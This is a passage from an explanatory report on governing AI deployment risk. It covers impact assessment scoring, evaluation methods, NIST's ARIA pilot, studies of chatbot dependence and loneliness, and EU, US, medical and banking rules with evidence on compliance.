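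The company consults people before it settles on these changes. The clerks could probably have told it about the payment plans on the first day. A debt charity, some customers in arrears and some Spanish speakers would know about other problems. The company should record what they said, what it changed as a result, and why it rejected the rest. Whoever signs the assessment accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf, so the signer, like the person who approves the launch, should have no stake in the savings. The signed assessment should also give a date for the next review.

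### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canadian federal departments have to complete a public template, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they automate administrative decisions. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. A department answers 65 questions about risk, and riskier answers earn more points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
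|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern measures against the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels: little or no impact (up to 25%), moderate (26–50%), high (51–75%) or very high (76–100%).

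Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is high impact. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is moderate impact. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions depend on the impact level. At every level, the department has to consult its lawyers, test and monitor outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff prioritise claims, completed under an earlier version of the tool, records a score of 30 points. This put the system on the lowest level, so the department needed no peer review and did not have to give notice.

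Under this scoring, a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 31% and count as moderate. Such a system would normally score points in other areas too, but this extreme case shows how much the result depends on the data questions. A department that doesn't know an answer has to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict for questions about safeguards, where the department gets no credit, but lenient for questions about risk, where not knowing lowers the risk score.

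The tool is open source and any organisation may use it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The utility would have to add its own questions, because the tool is for assessing decisions and a billing assistant mostly gives information.

### Ways of measuring effects

An assessment before launch consists mostly of predictions. The company can check them in several ways:

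| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User test: watch a few people try the system | Confusing wording, common mistakes | Rare problems, effects that take weeks |
| Field test: let ordinary people use it for realistic tasks | How people use it and what they think of it | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system caused a change | Rare harms, effects on people outside the trial |
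| Staged release | Problems in real use, while few people are exposed | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| Analysis of conversations | Patterns across millions of exchanges | What people do afterwards |
| Complaints and appeals | Harms that nobody thought to measure | Harms that people don't notice or report |

A user test with ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one who runs into a problem that affects one user in five. For a problem that affects one in 100, the chance is about 10%. User tests are therefore good for fixing an awkward screen but provide little evidence about safety.

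Only a randomised trial separates the system's effect from everything else that changes at the same time. The utility could send customers at random to the assistant or to a clerk and compare how many pay their next bill late. Suppose 5% of customers who reach a clerk pay late. If half of the 170 customers who miss out on a payment plan each week then pay late, the rate for the assistant will be 6%. The utility would need about 8,200 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It could enrol them in two weeks, but must do so before the clerks leave. Measuring the effect on Spanish speakers separately would take more than 30 weeks.

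In a staged release, the company might start with 1% of questions, which is 100 a week. This limits any damage, but a harm that occurs once in 1,000 questions would appear only about once every ten weeks. The company would also learn nothing about queues, since its clerks can easily handle the overflow from such a small group. A staged release can also serve as a randomised trial if the company chooses at random who gets the system first.

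Appeals can give a misleading picture of how often an AI system makes mistakes. Suppose a company's AI agent for billing disputes refuses 1,000 requests for credit, 40 customers appeal, and staff overturn 10 of the refusals. At least 1% of all the refusals were wrong, but if the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be 25%. The company can get a better estimate by having staff review a random sample of 100 of the 960 unappealed refusals.

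### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried to combine several of these methods in its ARIA pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks. A TV guide had to discuss series without spoilers, a meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to give factual advice. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

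NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer asked an application scripted questions to check that it could do what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in everyday life. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators marked the conversations. The annotators often found the marking difficult. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they could not decide in 111 (NIST, 2025).

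Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST turned the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The scores for three of the applications draw on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
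| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The applications did different tasks, so their scores can't be compared with one another. Within each application, the kind of test made a large difference. The TV guide did worse with field testers than with scripted questions. The field testers reported no spoilers but gave it a risk score of 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, and a test for spoilers alone would have missed these problems.

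The meal planner did much worse with scripted questions than with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the model may have struggled with scripted questions, or that those questions may not have resembled real use. The samples were also small. In the field tests, annotators gave the meal planner a risk score of 3.56 and users gave it 2.03, which lends some support to the first explanation. A user with an allergy could rate a recipe highly and still be harmed by it.

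The pilot measured impacts only indirectly. Field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the questionnaire couldn't show whether they cooked it or what happened next. The scores have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. In later rounds, organisations are to adapt the scores to their own risk tolerances, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

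### Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

Researchers have measured longer-term effects in trials of general chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it and slightly lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.10 for dependence, on a five-point scale, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale.

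The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused either effect. Participants chose how long to chat, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have been seasonal. Among people who chatted for the same length of time, both voices were associated with less dependence than text. But people talked to the voices for longer, and a comparison at equal time leaves out any harm the voices did by keeping people talking.

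A companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence, so that no person had to read them. Most of the users studied showed few such signs, but a small group accounted for a disproportionate share. A developer that tracks only the average user could therefore miss the people most at risk. The analysis covered conversations in English, and the model sometimes misclassified them.

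Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how strongly a chatbot tries to befriend the user, which a developer can control. They altered the inner workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or colder, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Those with the friendlier versions reported about 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also became more interested in AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse than with the colder versions. Moderately friendly versions created the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level.

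Kirk and colleagues also counted people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The effect was larger, one more for every 11, when the friendly version also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics. This is stronger evidence for the concern about dependence from the OpenAI–MIT trial, although the pattern is not a medical diagnosis.

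In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and people in that group met others in person more often. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, wider well-being or hours worked.

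An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. One in five dropped out, including 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing participants.

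The trials partly disagree about heavy use. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who chatted for longer each day were lonelier. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI helped light and heavy daily users about equally, and helped people with older accounts more. Zhao's result on loneliness is easier to reconcile with Kirk's, because Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, while Zhao and colleagues compared having a chatbot with having none. If people stop asking friends and colleagues for help because a chatbot is quicker, it may not matter how friendly the chatbot is.

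Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, may have larger effects, but the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that among people who kept using them, more intense use predicted lower well-being later, with a coefficient of −0.11. Less time with people in person explained only −0.02. The study did not randomise use, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbots for comfort.

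### From a finding to a limit

One extra case of dependency per 23 users is 4.3 per 100. The developer of a friendly chatbot could set a limit of one extra case per 100, compared with a more reserved version. Suppose a fifth of users show this dependency with the reserved version, and the friendly version adds no cases. A trial would then need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the friendly version meets the limit. With 1,000 people in each group, the strictest limit the trial could test this reliably is about 4.5 per 100. A developer could therefore set a strict limit without running a trial large enough to tell whether the chatbot meets it.

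Triggers are easier to set because they only have to prompt a closer look. A developer could track how many of its heaviest users show signs of dependence in their conversations, and start a review when the share rises by a set amount after an update. It could also leave a random group of users on the old version for a month, then survey them and users of the new version about their well-being. This would be a better check than asking users whether they liked the new version, which is roughly what OpenAI did before it had to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

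At the utility, a sensible trigger for an investigation is the share of customers who ask the same question again within a week. If that share is normally 8%, chance alone will rarely move it by more than a percentage point in a week with 8,500 answers, so the company could investigate at 9%. The trigger would miss customers who got a correct due date but no payment plan, because they have no reason to ask again. To detect that problem, the company can use the 200 ordinary questions a week that clerks answer to keep in practice. If it assigns questions to clerks at random, the customers who asked them form a comparison group at no extra cost. After about 19 weeks, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise in late payments.

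### Who writes the assessment, and who reads it?

The organisation that wants to launch a system usually writes the assessment, and it has an incentive to find little wrong. To address this, Canada requires peer review at higher impact levels. NIST's Measure 1.3 calls for involving assessors who were not front-line developers. It also calls for consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance could reasonably conclude that it needn't consult anyone.

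Canada's scoring has the same weakness. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points for safeguards. A department needs 62 points for the deduction and can get 67 from the other questions, so it can earn the full deduction without consulting anybody. I would make consultation a condition for the deduction instead of a source of points.

Some researchers have tried to involve the public directly. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that developers' own red teams favour the developers' categories of harm over those that users might name. For the ARIA pilot, any adult living in the United States could join an online red-teaming event, and 457 people enrolled. A similar exercise in Singapore covered nine countries and languages. These events include people whom a company would never hire, but volunteers who enjoy breaking chatbots may have little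 in common with customers who can't pay their bills, so the utility would still need to talk to those customers.

Another criticism is that organisations assess a system once and file the result. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate in fast-changing conditions. The utility could also require a review whenever it adds a language or replaces the model, or when the system crosses a trigger.

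Publication makes it harder to hide a careless assessment. Canadian departments publish their final results online. A World Privacy Forum report, in a version republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes an immigration lawyer who uses these results to understand how algorithms affect decisions about clients. But departments publish the version they complete just before launch, when the design is largely fixed. Publishing the first version as well would give outsiders time to object. Even public bodies sometimes don't publish their results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day red-teaming exercise in October 2024, part of the ARIA programme, that found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The results were still unpublished when the article appeared.

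Canada's officials call their tool a work in progress and have repeatedly changed its questions and scoring, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Comparing each prediction with what happened would be a useful addition. If the utility expected 170 customers a week to miss out on a payment plan and later finds that 400 did, it should correct that figure and check the same team's other estimates.

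## What do laws and supervisors require, and do organisations comply?

The utility would probably break no AI law in the European Union or the United States if it ran its billing assistant without an error limit, a contingency plan or an impact assessment. It would still be liable for wrong information under ordinary law, as Air Canada was. Binding rules on AI focus on uses where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a loan or harm their health, and even these rules mostly let the organisation set its own numerical limits.

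### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in the electricity supply. Annex I lists laws on regulated products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts.

Answering billing questions is not on the list, so the main requirement for the billing assistant would be that customers are told they are dealing with an AI. Scoring people's creditworthiness is on the list, so the utility would be running a high-risk system if it let the assistant judge which customers were creditworthy enough for a payment plan. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in this way also takes on the developer's duties. A project team that quietly added credit checks would therefore take the assistant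 outside its approved operating range and make the utility legally responsible for the system's design.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces most of the relevant articles as amended this year. The Act's term for the developer is "provider".

| Article | Main duty for high-risk systems | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable, and test against thresholds set beforehand | Developer |
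| 13 | State the expected accuracy in the instructions, and what could lower it | Developer |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can spot anomalies, override it and stop it safely | Developer |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and keep it up | Developer |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deployer |
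| 27 | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| 72 | Collect data on performance after launch, under a written plan | Developer |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Developer |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an error limit. Developers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. But the Act contains no figures, and the developer usually judges whether its own residual risk is acceptable. For most Annex III uses, the developer also certifies its own compliance, since only biometric systems may need an outside body. NIST's framework has much the same weakness, but under the Act an authority can challenge a lax threshold, and fines for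 breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The deployer also gets a written accuracy figure that it can check against its own results.

The rules on contingency are stricter about stopping a system than about replacing it. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. Under Article 15, robustness "may" come from backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback is optional. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum number of overseers, so a company with too few clerks to take over the work could comply. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, given how often even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the Cologne experiment.

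Article 27 of the Act requires deployers to carry out an impact assessment. They must name the groups at risk, describe the harms, and say what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. They must also send the results to the authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

Article 73 shortens the 15-day reporting deadline to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Near-misses don't count as serious incidents, so the Act gives regulators no information about failures that somebody caught in time.

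### When the EU rules start to apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI in Annex I products. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

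Articles 72 and 73 of the Act were not postponed and formally apply already. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so the two articles can have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, which could leave developers three months to use them before the postponed rules apply.

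Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is on the market before that date, the developer may keep selling others of the same type and model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

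The exemption may discourage developers from fixing systems whose accuracy is falling. It lasts as long as the developer leaves the design alone, but an unchanged system's performance can still drift, and repairing it could make the whole Act apply. Much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

### US federal agencies

American federal agencies have to follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its minimum practices apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had until April 2026 to put seven practices in place:

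- test the system before use and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent review and a formal acceptance of the risk
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate the system
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

An agency that doesn't meet OMB's requirements must safely stop using the system. NIST's framework has no consequence as strong, but neither OMB nor NIST sets error limits. So an agency could test a benefits system, find that it wrongly refuses one claimant in 20, and still accept the risk.

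An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review waivers every year, report them to OMB and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. The number of waivers is a poor measure of compliance on its own, because an agency can avoid needing one by concluding that a system's output is one input among several and not a principal basis for the decision.

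### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve performance criteria for medical devices before a manufacturer relies on them. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is poorly suited to software that manufacturers want to retrain every few months, so in December 2022 Congress allowed *predetermined change control plans*, in which the manufacturer and the FDA agree on future changes in advance.

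Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, using images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92% of cases in a specified test. If it finds 91%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The changes also have to stay within the device's intended use, so the plan covers both how well the software must perform and what it may be used for.

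The plans are voluntary, and they cover changes to the software, not changes in the patients. If a hospital's patient population ages, the hospital still has to detect the resulting drift itself. The FDA's separate reporting rules are broader than Article 73 in one respect, because they cover some near-misses. Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days, and also malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again.

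### State laws that refer to NIST

A few US states have given the voluntary framework some legal weight. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. The defence is narrow because the act mainly prohibits deliberate abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and a company that misquotes tariffs by accident would not be violating it.

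Colorado went further in 2024 with an act on AI used in important decisions about people. The act required deployers to run a risk-management programme, judged partly against NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and gave a defence to companies that followed such a framework and corrected their own violations. The legislature then postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, to leave time for a rewrite, so a company that hopes to use the defence would need to check which text now applies. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is closer to the utility's business. It requires deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or another recognised one. The act would cover a system that balances the grid but not one that explains bills.

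These laws also leave it unclear how courts should decide whether a company "substantially complies" with NIST's framework, because the framework has no thresholds. A company with a lenient error limit and thorough paperwork would have a good argument that it does.

### Banking

American banks have managed the risks of statistical models for decades, and their supervisors replaced the main guidance in 2026. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued the earlier guidance together in April 2011, the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. The 2011 guidance called for independent validation of models, continuous monitoring, and a review of each model at least once a year.

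On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew it and issued a shorter text, numbered Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC (*Model Risk Management*, 2026) and SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text keeps the main ideas. A bank sets performance thresholds, compares its models' outputs with actual outcomes, and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model that keeps missing the thresholds. Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to get changes made, should challenge the models. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it compensates with measures such as tighter limits or closer monitoring.

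The new guidance is looser than the old guidance. It sets no fixed interval for reviews and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for not complying, though a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot, for which the agencies say only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't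 a license for inaction* that banks still had to deal with the risks.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. It is the counterpart to Bulletin 2026-13, since the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to the bulletin. It has sixteen components in six pillars, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises:

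| Pillar | What an examiner looks at | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is permitted to do | Record approved and excluded uses, who may start the system, its access to data, and when to suspend it |
| Risk | The consequences of a failure | Rate each use by its effect on customers, its autonomy and whether anyone can reverse its actions |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unsafe actions | Have people approve outputs, or watch with the power to intervene |
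| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Name owners, and set thresholds and rules for escalation |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | Test suspension, fallbacks, recovery and redress for customers |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Run tests, audits and checks on suppliers |

The OCC covers performance boundaries and contingency plans more fully than the EU Act does. Monitoring may address average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. The part on resilience extends to outside agents, such as a customer's own AI assistant that logs in to move money. The OCC judges risk by what a system can do rather than how advanced it is, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos.

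But the framework presents almost every suggestion as something a bank "may" do. It sets no enforceable standards and doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not even expected to assess themselves against it. Sensible banks will probably do so anyway, to learn what an examiner might ask and to find gaps before the examiner does, such as never having rehearsed switching off a chatbot.

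Examiners have also lost some leverage. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies adopted standards for warnings and enforcement that shift attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. Examiners may therefore give less weight to an untested contingency plan, which is only a process failure until the plan is needed. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop such policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The new standards have some merit, since examiners who concentrate on missing documents can overlook large losses. But that argument is weaker for rare failures, because a bank can go years without one, and during that time documents and drills are the only evidence that it is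 prepared.

### Do organisations comply?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the EU's high-risk rules, because the main duties don't apply until December 2027. American audits give an idea of what to expect. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data from 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted a required list of their AI uses. The audit predates M-25-21, but an agency can't apply that memo's minimum practices to all its systems if it doesn't know which ones it has.

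A year later the GAO reviewed federal assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. None of the assessments combined the size of a possible harm with its likelihood, and both are needed to judge whether a risk is within tolerance.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell which of the other 373 were exempt and which broke the law.

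Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Surveys suggest that private companies are more likely to have an AI policy than to plan for incidents or monitor their systems. In a 2025 survey for Pacific AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, 75% of respondents said their organisation had a policy on AI use, but only 54% had a plan for AI incidents and 48% monitored their live systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, 9% monitored theirs. IBM's 2025 report on data breaches, based on the Ponemon Institute's study of 600 breached organisations, found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

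None of these figures counts organisations with a written error limit, so they can't show how many monitor a system without having decided what result would be unacceptable. Both sponsors sell products that address the gaps they found, and Pacific AI's respondents were probably more interested in governance than most. The hospital survey by Chang and colleagues has a better sample but also relies on self-reports. Auditors in New York found 17 times as many problems as the department did, which is a reason to treat self-reported compliance with caution.

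### Do the practices reduce harm?

These audits and surveys measure whether organisations have policies, lists and plans, but not whether organisations that have them do less harm. IBM's report comes closest to measuring this. Breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of "shadow AI" (tools that employees use without approval). But organisations that lose track of their AI tools may be careless about security in general, and the study included only organisations that had suffered a breach.

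A convincing study would follow similar organisations over time and count wrong bills, refunds or injuries before and after some of them adopted error limits. This would be hard because organisations with good monitoring find more of their own errors, so they can look worse than those that don't check.

Surgery has had a similar debate for longer. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%, after eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths at 101 of these hospitals went from 0.71% before they adopted a checklist to 0.65% afterwards, a difference that chance could explain, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations.

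The two results may differ because Ontario's patients, who were already at lower risk, had less room to improve. Some of the gains in the first study may also have had causes other than the checklist. Or staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without making the checks. If so, a rule that measured only use of the checklist would have recorded almost complete success. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it counts companies' contingency plans without asking when they were last tested.

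### The dispute over voluntary frameworks

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that AI changes faster than legislation and that one set of rules can't suit both a chatbot and a water plant. Lawmakers agreed on dates for the AI Act's main duties, for example, before the technical standards existed, and had to postpone those duties less than a week before they were due to apply. The OCC, by contrast, calls its framework a living document and plans to update it regularly. A voluntary text can also include useful advice, such as how to treat near-misses, that would be hard to enforce as law.

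But voluntary frameworks can also be slow to change, as the long wait for NIST's revision shows. The flexibility also helps companies that want to do little. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary AI commitments they had made to the White House, and the average score was little more than half of the available points. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than they were credited for. Outsiders can't tell, which is a weakness of unchecked commitments.

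New York's experience shows that even a binding rule can have little effect in practice, although critics of voluntary frameworks usually want binding law. Outside review of results may matter more than whether a rule is mandatory. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's criteria before the manufacturer can use them, whereas most developers of Annex III systems will review their own under the AI Act.

Lawsuits can put pressure on companies without any new rule. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker. The increase is so large partly because few people used generative AI in 2021. Insurers could add pressure by charging more to companies that don't test their systems, but the same report found that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage. Lawsuits also work best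 for large losses, since few customers would sue over a wrong due date, even if the same mistake affected thousands of them.

A regulator could cheaply check a company's results directly for small, common errors. The utility's clerks already mark 400 answers a week, and a regulator could re-mark 100 of the answers they passed as correct. This would cost $500 at the utility example's invented price of $5 an answer. If 3% of the answers the clerks passed were wrong, the regulator would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
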